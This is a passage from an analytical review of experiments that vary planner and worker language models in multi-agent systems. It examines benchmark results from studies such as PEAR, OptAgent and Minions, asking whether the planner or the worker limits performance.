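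Luo and colleagues conclude that planning matters more as tasks become harder. Their code version supports this, since adding the small planner raised success by 43 points on basic tasks, 65 on intermediate ones and 70 on advanced ones. In the functions version, however, the gain was smaller on advanced tasks (50 points) than on basic ones (68). Planning can only get a hard task done if the worker can execute the steps. The advanced group also contains only ten tasks.

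Removing a planner can also make little difference to accuracy. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents Based on Large Language Models for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions about pictures when the picture alone isn't enough. Three agents vote on the answer, and each has a planner that decides which tools to use. The tools supply candidate answers from a vision model, facts from Wikipedia, and background knowledge written by a language model. Without the planners, accuracy fell from 55.6 to 54.7 per cent on the OK-VQA benchmark and from 53.8 to 52.8 per cent on the A-OKVQA benchmark.

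The second result is a difference of about ten questions in a thousand, so it may be noise. The first is also small but deserves more weight because it is based on roughly 5,000 questions. Removing the tools lowered scores only slightly more, by 1.2 to 1.5 points, so a planner can't add much by choosing well among them.

These planners also had little to decide. The most junior agent has one tool, so its planner can only choose whether to use it. The most senior has three, which allows eight combinations. No plan involves splitting a question or writing instructions for another model. The planner's prompt lists all three actions as an example response, which may have encouraged it to call every tool. If removing the planners meant that every tool ran every time, many questions would have gone through the same steps as before. The vote also limits the effect of a bad plan, because the two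 junior agents together can outvote the senior one.

The planner was LLaMA 2 7B, a small model that also answered the questions. A stronger model might have found more questions on which skipping a tool helps. Hu's experiment can't rule that out, because removing a mediocre planner shows only what that planner contributed.

### A stronger planner with mixed results

In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested newer models with real online tools. They replaced GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner in seven versions of an agent. The 24 tasks have deliberately vague instructions, and each needs tools from two or three servers. For each run, a third model, o4-mini, graded how well the agent completed the task, chose its tools and planned its steps.

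The plain version of the agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, so it can react to each result. In the other six versions, the planner first tries out its calls on a world model (here, a model that predicts what a tool would return), then runs the resulting plan on the real tools. Three of these versions build up a single plan, while the other three use a tree search to explore several possible sequences of calls before choosing one. In these tests, none of the six could revise its plan once the real calls had begun.

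| Agent | World model | GPT-OSS-120B as planner | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 36.1 | 56.6 | +20.5 |
| Single plan | GPT-OSS-120B | 37.5 | 52.1 | +14.6 |
| Single plan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 50.3 | +7.9 |
| Single plan | Arctic-AWM-4B | 36.4 | 49.3 | +12.9 |
| Tree search | GPT-OSS-120B | 44.8 | 38.7 | −6.1 |
| Tree search | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 38.1 | −4.7 |
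| Tree search | Arctic-AWM-4B | 30.1 | 36.0 | +5.9 |

Switching to the stronger planner raised the overall score by 20 points in the plain agent but lowered it by 6 in the first tree-search agent. A developer who had tested only one of these agents would have either concluded that the planner matters enormously or gone back to the weaker model.

The component scores suggest what went wrong in the tree search. With GPT-OSS-120B as the world model, the stronger planner fulfilled more of each task (46 per cent against 33). But the score for how well the tools' results supported the answer fell from 51 to 33, and the score for choosing suitable tools fell from 60 to 38. The agent also called fewer tools, 1.9 per task instead of 2.4. Claude may have relied more on knowledge from its training, or relied too heavily on the world model's predictions and so skipped calls it needed. Because task fulfilment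 improved, a different weighting of the component scores could turn the overall loss into a gain.

The plain agent made 29.78 tool calls per task with Claude as planner, compared with 7.04 with GPT-OSS-120B. Claude tended to make about two calls per round, while GPT-OSS-120B made one. With Claude, a task took 215 seconds instead of 64 and used about twice as many tokens. The swap therefore changed how much the system did as well as how well it planned, and part of the 20-point gain may be the result of more attempts.

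With Claude as the planner, agents with a world model made between 1.12 and 7.91 calls per task. Ganapavarapu and Patel argue from this that a stronger planner makes a world model more valuable, because the planner's exploration would otherwise become expensive. That argument is reasonable with respect to cost, but the plain Claude agent had the best score of all fourteen combinations on the original measure of quality.

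Five of the six agents with world models overtake the plain agent, but only on a revised score that includes "execution quality". Half of this component depends on how few calls an agent makes: the agent with the most calls gets 0 and the one with the fewest gets 100. The plain agent makes the most calls, so it gets 0. The agent with 1.12 calls per task gets 100, although it completed its tasks much less well. Whether 30 calls are wasteful depends on what they cost and whether they can do damage. For free look-ups, they may be worthwhile.

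The sample is small, and its size varies by row. Dividing the total token counts by the averages per task implies that most of the single-plan runs covered only 8 to 11 tasks, so their scores may reflect an easier or harder selection of tasks. The plain and tree-search agents had 23 or 24 tasks under both planners, so the contrast between a large gain and a small loss is better supported than the results in the rows in between.

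### What a planner swap leaves open

Changing only the planner doesn't show how much of a system's failure is due to the worker. Suppose a new planner raises a system's score from 40 to 60 per cent. The remaining failures could all be due to the worker or all due to the planner, and the score alone can't show which of the two to improve next. The kitchen game avoids this problem because its characters can't fail. In systems with real workers, only an experiment that also changes the worker can distinguish the two cases.

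Swapping the planner also doesn't show which of its jobs made the difference. In most of these systems the planner also reads the results, and often writes the answer, so a better reader or writer would look like a better planner. One could separate the jobs by having several models write plans for the same requests and giving all the plans to one fixed model that directs the workers, checks the results and writes the answer. Differences in score would then come from the plans alone. This design would suit *HuggingGPT*, which plans everything in advance, but not the plain agent of Ganapavarapu and Patel or the dispatcher of Gong and colleagues, for which reading the last result is part of planning the next step.

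## Experiments that vary planner and worker together

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied both the planner and the worker on 84 everyday tasks: 14 in banking, 17 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 33 in email, calendars and files. One task is to check whether a lunchtime slot is free and, if it is, create a calendar event that invites Sarah. Software then looks for an event with the right title, time and guests, so no model has to grade the result.

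Dong and colleagues tested 23 pairs of planner and worker, with both models in each pair from the same family. Each pair attempted every task five times. The tasks came from an existing benchmark, AgentDojo, but the researchers dropped some that never succeeded, so the absolute scores are slightly inflated. They don't report scores for models working alone, so their results can't show whether any pair beat a single model.

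### Main effects and interaction

Four of the pairs combine two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano, in every possible way. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Planner | GPT-5-nano as worker | GPT-5-mini as worker | Gain from the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 57.7 | 48.7 | −9.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.8 | 70.2 | −1.6 |
| Gain from the better planner | +14.1 | +21.5 | |

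The better planner adds 14.1 points with the weaker worker and 21.5 with the better one, so the planner's main effect is the average, 17.8 points. The better worker lowers the team's score by 9.0 points with the weaker planner and by 1.6 with the better one, so the worker's main effect is −5.3 points. The interaction is the difference between the two worker effects, −1.6 − (−9.0), or 7.4 points. The two planner gains differ by the same amount. The positive interaction here means only that the better worker does less harm when the planner is better.

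The strangest result is that the nano planner did worse with the mini worker than with a nano worker. Dong and colleagues don't explain this. The worker's prompt requires it to carry out the plan exactly, so perhaps mini follows bad plans more closely than nano does, but that is a guess. The nine-point gap could also be due to chance, though that is not very likely. The paper describes its error margins as standard errors in one place and as standard deviations in another. The gap is about two standard errors if the margins are standard errors, and about five if they are standard deviations.

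Comparing each planner with the next one down gives six such two-by-two tables across the four model families. These are the effects computed from them, in percentage points:

| Planners compared | Workers compared | Better planner | Better worker | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | +17.8 | −5.3 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash | +20.9 | +13.9 | +19.3 |
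| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | −0.1 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash | +6.2 | +22.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 | −1.8 | +3.0 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, V3 | DeepSeek R1, V3 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

### A threshold or a general rule

Dong and colleagues conclude that the planner influences performance more than the worker does, and that a strong planner makes the choice of worker less important. Their scores only partly support this. The planner has a large effect in the two comparisons where one planner is GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other four, the better planner adds at most six points, and in three of them it adds nothing.

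The choice of worker can also matter a lot under a strong planner. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, replacing the 2.0 Flash worker with 2.5 Flash raised the score from 48.6 to 69.0 per cent. With 2.0 Flash as the planner, the same replacement raised it only from 29.6 to 33.8 per cent. So the worker mattered more when the planner was good enough to use it, which is roughly the opposite of the second claim.

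These results fit a capability threshold for planners better than a general rule that the planner matters more than the worker. Of the planners tested, only GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash fall below the threshold on these tasks. The threshold for workers seems to be lower. With GPT-5 as the planner, GPT-5-nano was at least as good a worker as GPT-5 (72.3 per cent against 68.1), but using GPT-5-nano as the planner lowered the team's score by 14 to 22 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash was too weak for either role.

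The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak, though, because each of these two families has only one planner below it. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens would produce similar scores, and it seems to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's six-point lead over 2.5 Flash better than a threshold does.

In the Gemini results, the planner and worker also interact more than the chain model's multiplication can explain. In that model, a better worker raises the score by the same proportion under any planner. In the Gemini results, using 2.5 Flash as the worker raised the score by 58 per cent under the 2.5 Flash planner and by 14 per cent under the 2.0 Flash planner. One likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. If a weak planner gets only the easy tasks right, a weak worker can finish most of those too, so a better worker adds little.

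### More rounds and a memory of them

The similar results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 as planners may depend on the set-up. With GPT-5-nano as the worker, the system completed 72.3 per cent of tasks when GPT-5 planned and 71.8 per cent when GPT-5-mini did. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues allowed more rounds of planning and execution, and the figures rose to 86.6 per cent with GPT-5 and 81.6 per cent with GPT-5-mini.

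That test also varied which agents kept a record of earlier rounds, and GPT-5 led by 4 to 10 points in all four versions. A better planner may therefore help little when it has few chances to react to results, and more when it has many. But DeepSeek R1 and V3 were still level in the longer test, so extra rounds don't always reveal a difference.

The planner's record raised the score more than the better model did. GPT-5 without the record scored 75.1 per cent, less than GPT-5-mini with it. Giving the worker a record as well changed the GPT scores by less than two points. Removing the error messages in the kitchen game had a similar effect.

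### How much the prompts leave to the worker

The prompts in *PEAR* give the planner almost every decision. The planner sees the full list of tools, can read the state of the mailbox or bank account, and must name the exact tool and inputs for each step in a strict format that software can read. The worker must carry out the steps in order, without skipping any or adding its own. For the lunch with Sarah, the planner can look at the calendar and then write the call that creates the event, including the title, time and guests, so the worker only has to copy the call.

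The planner is bound to matter more in such a system than in one where it sets goals and the worker chooses the tools. GPT-5-nano's poor results as a planner may reflect trouble with the strict format as much as poor planning. The task scores don't show how much each contributed, and the same was true for the models that scored zero in the kitchen.

Another way to isolate the plan is to fix it and vary the worker. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) gave workers on retail customer-service tasks either a fixed plan or a sham plan as a placebo. Across four worker models and 23 tasks, the real plan raised success by about 7 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 13. One worker, a Qwen model, did 17 points better with a plan it wrote itself than with the sham. Its own plan also scored about 3 points above the fixed one, but with an interval from −8 to +15. These results don't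 show whether a stronger model would have written a better plan for that worker.

### Five planners and five workers

*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) tested a larger grid of planner and worker models. Its system answers questions about building energy use by running a simulator. One request is to find how energy use, cost and comfort would change with a more efficient cooling system and a bigger battery, and what cooling the building in advance would add. The planner can call on 11 specialists with 72 tools between them. For this request, it has to arrange three simulations and then compare them in stages, because the comparison tool accepts only two cases at a time.

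The benchmark has 53 requests. Jiang and colleagues ran each one with all 25 pairs of planner and worker in three modes, for 3,975 runs in total:

- In the one-stage mode, the planner reads the full descriptions of all tools and writes a complete plan, with tools and inputs.
- In the two-stage mode, it picks the tools from a list of names, then reads only their descriptions and fills in the inputs.
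- In the decentralised mode, it decides the steps and the specialists, and each specialist picks its own tools and inputs.

Accuracy depended mostly on the planner. Upgrading it raised accuracy a lot even with small workers, while upgrading the workers under a weak planner did little. With GPT-4o mini, the strongest planner, accuracy could exceed 90 per cent even in the one-stage mode, the worst of the three modes overall.

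The mode had a large effect on the weaker planners. Averaged over all pairs and the four measures of accuracy, scores were about 26 per cent in the one-stage mode, 70 in the two-stage mode and 66 in the decentralised mode. If GPT-4o mini averaged about 90 per cent in the one-stage mode, the other four planners must have averaged about 10. The same calculation gives them roughly 64 in the two-stage mode. A shorter prompt closed most of the gap between planners, much as better examples in the prompt reduced GPT-4's lead in *HuggingGPT*. A developer with a weak planner could have gained more from splitting the prompt in two than from most changes of worker.

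Four limits make the result less general than a 25-cell grid suggests.

**The strongest planner in the grid is a small model, GPT-4o mini.** It was the weaker of the two planners that Luo and colleagues tested. If a model of that size already does well on the building requests, the grid only covers planners below or near the capability the task needs, and it can't show whether a more capable planner would help.

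**Size is a poor measure of capability here.** The other four models ran on local machines. Three are Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the fourth is Gemma 2, from a different family, with 9 billion. The 4B model did worse than the 1.7B one. It scored zero in 49 per cent of runs, against 45 per cent for the smaller model, and its accuracy in choosing tools for requests that involved several specialists was 44 per cent, against 57 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a mid-sized model attempts to improve on its instructions but isn't capable enough to do so. The 30B model was slightly worse than the 9B one in several pairings, which they suspect was due to timeouts and crashes on overloaded hardware. Given these irregularities among the local models, part of GPT-4o mini's lead may come from running as a reliable commercial service.

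**Each combination ran each request only once.** The large contrasts are safe, but small differences between neighbouring cells are not.

**The scores measure agreement with an expected plan.** Jiang and colleagues wrote down which specialists, tools, steps and inputs each request should involve, then counted how many appeared in the record of the run. They did not grade the final answer. In the two centralised modes, the planner chooses nearly everything that counts towards the score, so the scoring method accounts for part of its measured influence. A worker that reached the right energy figure by a different method would lose points.

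### When workers depart from the plan

Jiang and colleagues also found that workers followed the plan in 82.7 per cent of the 2,650 runs in the centralised modes. That is far more often than in the generic set-up described earlier, though the two studies measured plan-following differently.

Workers smaller than their planner followed the plan in 86.6 per cent of runs, and workers larger than their planner did so about 8 percentage points less often. This may be because stronger workers are more willing to overrule a plan, as Jiang and colleagues think. But a worker can be larger than its planner only if the planner isn't the largest model, so these pairs have weaker planners on average and probably worse plans. The larger workers might therefore have departed from plans more often because the plans couldn't be carried out.

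Runs that followed the plan had an average accuracy of 52.5 per cent, and those that departed from it scored about 26 points lower. The details suggest that the scoring rule explains some of this:

| What the worker changed | Share of departures (%) | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out tools | 59.0 | −39.1 |
| Changed inputs | 20.3 | +9.9 |
| Several kinds of change | 17.2 | −30.3 |
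| Added tools | 3.5 | +1.9 |

The score for tools is the share of expected tools that the worker used, so leaving out a tool can never raise the score and adding one can never lower it. This rule would produce the observed pattern even if workers departed from plans at random. It also fits the finding that departures lowered the score by 30 points on the simplest requests and only 10 on the most complex, since a worker that drops the only tool in a plan loses its whole score.

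The evidence that changing inputs improves results is stronger. Workers that kept the plan's structure but corrected a value tended to do better, although the result is only just significant at the 5 per cent level. This modestly supports letting a specialist adjust details within its own field. The decentralised mode, which lets specialists choose both tools and inputs, scored only about 4 points below the two-stage mode, but its runs took about 36 per cent longer.

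### Planner size and step-by-step reasoning

A planner can become more capable by being larger or by reasoning at length before it acts. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, separated these with Qwen3 models, whose step-by-step reasoning developers can switch on and off. A planner directs three workers: one searches the web, one writes and runs code, and one reads files. The main test is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that often need several tools. With an 8B planner, the team answered this many of them correctly:

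| Planner's reasoning | 1.7B workers | 8B workers | 32B workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 13 | 21 | 22 |
| On | 38 | 38 | 39 |

8B workers answered eight more questions than 1.7B workers when the planner's reasoning was off, but no more when it was on. A better planner thus reduced the benefit of a better worker, so the two behaved as substitutes in the terms of the probability models. In the comparison of the two Gemini Flash models, a better planner increased that benefit, so planner and worker behaved as complements.

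Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner's capacity drives performance more than the workers' does. This is clearly true of the planner's reasoning but hardly seems true of its size. With reasoning switched on in every model, an 8B planner with 8B workers answered 41 questions and a 32B planner with the same workers answered 35. The six-question difference could easily be noise, but it is no evidence that the larger planner is better. Żywot and colleagues do report moderate gains from the 32B planner, though smaller than the gain from switching on reasoning in the 8B planner.

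They also switched on reasoning in different parts of a team made up entirely of 8B models. The scores are percentages of correct answers. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, AIME has competition mathematics problems, and MuSiQue has questions that take several linked look-ups to answer.

| Which models reason | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
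| Workers only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Planner only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| Both | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 |

Reasoning helped most in the planner on three of the four benchmarks, but on MuSiQue it helped just as much in the workers. A fifth benchmark was too hard to be informative, with scores between 3.5 and 4.5 per cent. On average, reasoning added 6.1 seconds per question in the workers but only 0.6 seconds in the planner, because the planner then needed fewer steps.

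On one GAIA question about a line of dialogue in an online video, the planner without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool fifteen times in a row until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it identified that it had no such tool and found the line with a single web search. Reasoning could also do harm, as it sometimes led the planner to conclude that a source was inaccessible without trying to open it, or to search only for an answer it had already assumed.

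### Gains that don't come from the workers

The 8B model with reasoning solved 22 of the 60 AIME mathematics problems alone and 33 as the planner of a team. The workers can't have contributed to this gain, because the planner called no tools on AIME when its reasoning was on.

The gain seems to come from the team's memory, a summary of progress that the planner starts from each round. Without it, the team solved 22 problems, the same number as the model alone. The pattern was similar on GPQA, where the model scored 50.0 per cent alone, 58.6 with the team and 50.5 with the team but no memory. The planner used tools only five times on the 198 questions.

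On GAIA the workers did matter, since removing the web searcher cut the score from 23.0 to 13.3 per cent. But delegation added little even there. The 8B team answered 38 questions, while a single 8B model that reasoned and used the tools directly answered 36. Żywot and colleagues emphasise that the team matched a single 32B model with the same tools, but the single 8B model was only two questions behind both.

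The reasoning planner made an average of 1.1 tool calls per question instead of 2.7 and solved more of the problems itself, which also helps explain why the size of the workers stopped mattering. The planner improved mainly by becoming a better solver, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a weak planner to direct strong specialists.

Reasoning made no comparable difference in the tests by Dong and colleagues. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, planned as well as V3, which doesn't. Both may be capable enough to plan hotel bookings and lunches, while an 8B model without reasoning is not capable enough to plan for GAIA.

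### Newer results from incomplete grids

Several other experiments from 2026 bear on these findings, although none crosses planners and workers fully.

*DCAS* (2026) supports the idea that the best planner isn't always the most capable model. A 30B worker scored 57.8 per cent with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but between 54.2 and 56.0 per cent with plans from the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. The paper suggests that Opus may write plans that assume more reasoning than a 30B model can manage, while Sonnet spells out more of the steps. It also suggests that the software around the planner may suit Sonnet better. An experiment that pairs each planner with both weaker and stronger workers could help to decide between these explanations. With a stronger worker, Opus should catch up if its plans were too demanding for the 30B model, and stay behind if the software caused the gap.

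In *PEAR*, the results for the older pair of Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, don't fit the first explanation. If it were right, Opus should have lost most when planning for a weaker worker. Sonnet 4 planned better than Opus 4.1 when Sonnet 4 was the worker (84.9 per cent against 80.6), but the two were about level when the worker was the weaker Sonnet 3.7.

In *Dr. MAS* (2026), researchers trained models together as a team to answer search questions. A 7B model directing two 3B workers did about as well as a team of only 7B models, at 42 per cent lower cost. The paper concludes that a stronger model at the top is enough, but it doesn't compare this team with a 3B model directing 7B workers or with a team of only 3B models. If both of those had done equally well, the right conclusion would be that 3B models suffice for every role.

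Two further studies disagree about which models benefit from a more elaborate division of work. *The Harness Effect* (2026) tested six models with simpler and more structured software for running agents. The structured version reduced quality in seven of 48 combinations of model and task type, all involving the three smaller models. On tool use, it raised Claude Sonnet's quality score by 0.10 and lowered a Qwen model's by 0.15. These results are consistent with a capability threshold below which coordination reduces quality.

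Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, found something closer to the reverse. They let eight current models either work alone or delegate parts of 166 office and research tasks. Delegation generally raised costs. It also made most of the open models faster and more successful, but it made the closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, slower and less successful. Unnecessary delegation was part of the problem, since the researchers had marked 77 of the tasks as needing none. A planner that can already do the work well alone has less to gain from workers, and handing work over still adds cost. The experiment compares models rather than planner–worker pairs, so it can't show whether the closed models would have gained from specialists stronger than themselves.

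## Experiments on search and long documents

A planner can usually see the situation it is planning for when it books a hotel or runs a kitchen, but often can't when it searches the web or answers questions about long documents, because reading everything would be too slow or expensive. Workers read the material instead and send back short reports. In the retailer example, a worker might read a 200-page filing and report the correct debt figure but leave out a note about shop leases. Unless the planner had already considered leases, nothing it receives would lead it to check them.

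The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states this limit exactly. If a planner knows a document only through a report, its answer can't contain more information about the document than the report does. A more capable planner can use the report better, but it can't recover information the worker left out. This is a good reason to expect workers to limit performance more here than in *PEAR*, where the planner could read the mailbox or calendar itself.

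But the theorem applies to all the reports together, and the planner influences what they contain. It sets what each worker looks for, and it can query a worker again or send two workers to the same source and compare their answers. The same workers may therefore produce better reports with a good planner than with a poor one.

### Measuring what a summary preserves

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied the simplest version of this arrangement. A small model, called the reader here, summarizes a document for a particular question, and a second model answers the question from the summary alone. To judge the summaries separately from the answers, the researchers estimated the mutual information between document and summary, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

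For each dataset they typically took 20 documents and had the reader write 20 summaries of each. The calculation for one summary has three steps:

1. A language model gives the probability of writing exactly this summary from its own document.
2. The same model gives the probability of writing it from each of the 20 documents, and these are averaged.
3. The first probability is divided by the average, and the logarithm of the result is the summary's score.

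In symbols, with z for the summary, x for its own document and x₁ to x₂₀ for all the documents, the score is

log [ p(z|x) / mean of p(z|x₁), …, p(z|x₂₀) ]

The estimate is the average score over all 400 summaries. A summary that fits every document equally well has a ratio of 1 and scores 0. One that fits only its own document has a ratio of 20 and scores about 4.3 bits, the maximum with 20 documents. One that fits two documents equally well scores 3.3 bits. Dividing the estimate by summary length in tokens (words or pieces of words) gives the information per token.

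The smallest readers sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly used a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters from a different family to calculate the probabilities. Changing this model moved all the estimates up or down together but did not change the trends.

A summary can score well on this measure by identifying its document, even if it doesn't contain the answer. One question in LongHealth, a set of invented medical records, asks which heart procedure a Mr Fisher had in May 1995. One summary described his urological treatment in March 2020 and didn't mention his heart. It would probably still score close to the maximum, because it names the patient and fits nobody else's records. The measure also stops distinguishing between readers when documents are easy to tell apart. On FinanceBench, which uses company filings, it levelled off with 3B readers.

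Even so, the estimate tracked answer quality fairly well. On a collection of web pages, the more information the summaries carried, the less surprising the correct answers were to a fixed model (correlation −0.84).

### A larger reader or a larger answering model

Enlarging the reader improved accuracy far more than enlarging the answering model. On LongHealth, replacing a 1.5B-parameter Qwen 2.5 reader with a 7B one raised accuracy by about 60 per cent. Enlarging the answering model from 70B to 405B raised accuracy by at most 12 per cent on LongHealth and at most 1 per cent on FinanceBench.

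The 7B reader's summaries were less than a quarter as long as the 1.5B reader's, so extra text can't explain the larger reader's gain. Because it wrote less, the 7B reader needed only 1.3 per cent more computation per summary. With readers of 7B or 8B, the system scored 4 points higher on LongHealth than GPT-4o did when it read the records itself.

He and colleagues conclude that developers should put computing power into the reader first. That is sound advice for a developer choosing between these particular upgrades, but it is not a fair general comparison of the two roles, because the readers were at the bottom of the size range and the answering models at the top. Answering models also improved with size from 1B, levelling off somewhere between 8B and 70B. Each role may therefore have a size beyond which a larger model helps little, with the 1.5B reader below that size for its role and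 the 70B answering model above it.

The researchers also fitted a regression to individual answers, using answering models from 1B to 405B. The reader's model family mattered most, followed by its size and then the size of the answering model. The regression can't show an interaction between reader and answering model, because it has no term for one.

The samples are small, and the reader's job on FinanceBench was easier than it would be in practice. The filings average about 120,000 tokens, but the researchers gave the reader only the 21,500 tokens around the passage that held the answer. The reader therefore didn't have to find the right part of the filing, which could be the hardest step in the retailer example.

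### Is condensing a worker's job?

The experiment shows that reading a long record is harder for a small model than answering from good notes. This seems to favour the hypothesis that the worker limits the system, but it doesn't show that workers matter more than planners, because the answering model in the main tests doesn't plan. Every reader gets the user's question and a standard prompt, so the answering model doesn't split the question, choose a worker or write instructions.

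The reader is also an unusual worker because it selects what is relevant, which determines what information the other model receives. A planner that reads everything and combines the results makes this selection itself. Condensing is most like ordinary worker tasks when the instruction is narrow ("find total revenue for 2015") and most like planning when the instruction is to keep whatever matters.

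How much a planner could repair by asking again depends on the type of error. When the readers failed, the summary contained a wrong answer in 36 per cent of cases, no answer in 33 per cent, and an answer missing some necessary details in 30 per cent. A planner can easily notice a missing answer, but a wrong date looks just like a right one, and an incomplete list of tumour sites may look complete. In a small test, He and colleagues let a 405B model question a 3B reader for up to three rounds. The second round added information, but the third did not.

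### A planner that never reads the document

In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) gave a real planning role to the model that answers the question. They aimed to save money by having a small model on the user's own computer read long documents for a large model in the cloud. They tested this on FinanceBench, LongHealth and QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. To make the task harder, they added the records of ten other patients to each LongHealth file and ten other papers to each QASPER file.

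In the simpler of two designs, the planner and the reader chat until the planner can answer. In the other, the planner writes a short program that cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, so the planner can create hundreds of small jobs without seeing the text. The reader does the jobs in parallel and abstains when a chunk has nothing relevant. The planner receives the remaining answers, each with a citation, and either writes the final answer or starts another round.

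The table gives average accuracy (%) over the three datasets with GPT-4o as the planner. GPT-4o scored 72% when it read the documents itself.

| Reader | Reader alone | Chat with planner | Planner splits the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 21 | 52 | 66 |
| Llama 8B | 44 | 63 | 71 |
| Lead of the larger reader | 23 | 11 | 5 |

The reader's size mattered less when its instructions were better. A separate test of the 3B reader suggests why. It answered 70 per cent of one-part questions correctly, but only 40 per cent of two-part questions and 15 per cent of four-part ones. The chain model would predict 49 and 24 per cent, so combining the parts seems to have caused additional errors. Accuracy also fell from 59 to 46 per cent when the text grew from about 500 tokens to 65,000. A planner that splits both the question and the document gives the reader simpler questions and shorter texts,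 so good planning can partly make up for a less capable worker.

There is a limit to this. With a 1B reader, the split design reached only about half of GPT-4o's own accuracy.

Narayan and colleagues also changed the planner while keeping the 3B reader. These are the results for the split design, in per cent, with averages computed from them:

| Planner | LongHealth | QASPER | FinanceBench | Average |
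|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 53 | 67 | 62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62 | 61 | 63 | 62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 57 | 65 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 51 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 43 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 14 | 18 | 23 |

The paper compares GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 and concludes that the design works similarly with different models. That holds for the planners near the top of the table, but the bottom two barely improved on the 21 per cent that the 3B reader scored without a planner. Even a planner more than twenty times the size of its reader was too weak to help much.

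This planner swap tests seven planners, more than most of the experiments described so far, and the scores look like a threshold effect. Four of the planners average between 62 and 69, and two are far below. GPT-4o mini, a small model, is level with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's lead is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports 56 per cent on QASPER and 73 on FinanceBench for the same pair, which would lower its average to 66. FinanceBench also has at most 64 questions, so gaps of several points there can be due to chance.

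The two weakest planners may have failed for reasons other than poor plans, such as errors in the programs they had to write. They also had smaller context windows than the others, about 8,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 16,000 for GPT-3.5. With the 3B reader, GPT-4o received over 20,000 tokens per question across several calls on LongHealth and FinanceBench, but fewer than 6,000 on QASPER. GPT-3.5 did much better on QASPER than on the other two, which is consistent with long input being its problem, but Llama 3 did worst on QASPER.

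The planner and reader together never beat GPT-4o working alone on average, but they cost much less. With the 8B reader, the split design cost 4 cents per question, compared with 23 for GPT-4o alone, counting the local model as free. Spending more raised accuracy. Going from one instruction per round to 16 added up to 14 points and doubled the text the planner read. Having the reader attempt each job 32 times added about 7 points and multiplied that text by five.

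An ordinary keyword search could sometimes replace the reader. On FinanceBench, GPT-4o gave better answers when it was passed the 50 or more best-matching passages than when it read the whole document. Keyword search worked much less well for summarising novels, where the important material is spread throughout the book. A grading model gave it 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the team and 3.1 for GPT-4o alone. How good a worker has to be therefore depends on whether the relevant text is easy to find.

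### Teams of Claude models searching the web

Searching the web gives workers more freedom than reading a given document, because they must also find the sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers the abilities and risks of Claude Opus 4.5, includes a test with difficult search questions from an internal benchmark. The planner had no web access. It could only start workers, which searched and read pages in parallel, and combine their reports. Of the three models tested, Haiku 4.5 is the smallest and Opus 4.5 the most capable.

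| Planner | Workers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus 4.5 alone) | – | 74.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5 |

With Sonnet workers, replacing the Sonnet planner with Opus raised the score by 19 points. With the Opus planner, upgrading the workers from Haiku to Opus raised the score by 5 points, and Sonnet workers did slightly worse than Haiku workers. Anthropic also tested the Sonnet planner with Haiku and Opus workers, and found that Opus was the better planner with all three worker models.

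The argument about reports would suggest the opposite result. The Sonnet workers had the same abilities and web access under both planners, so they could have found the same facts. The Sonnet planner seems to have given them less useful tasks or made poorer use of their results. Like most planner swaps, this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

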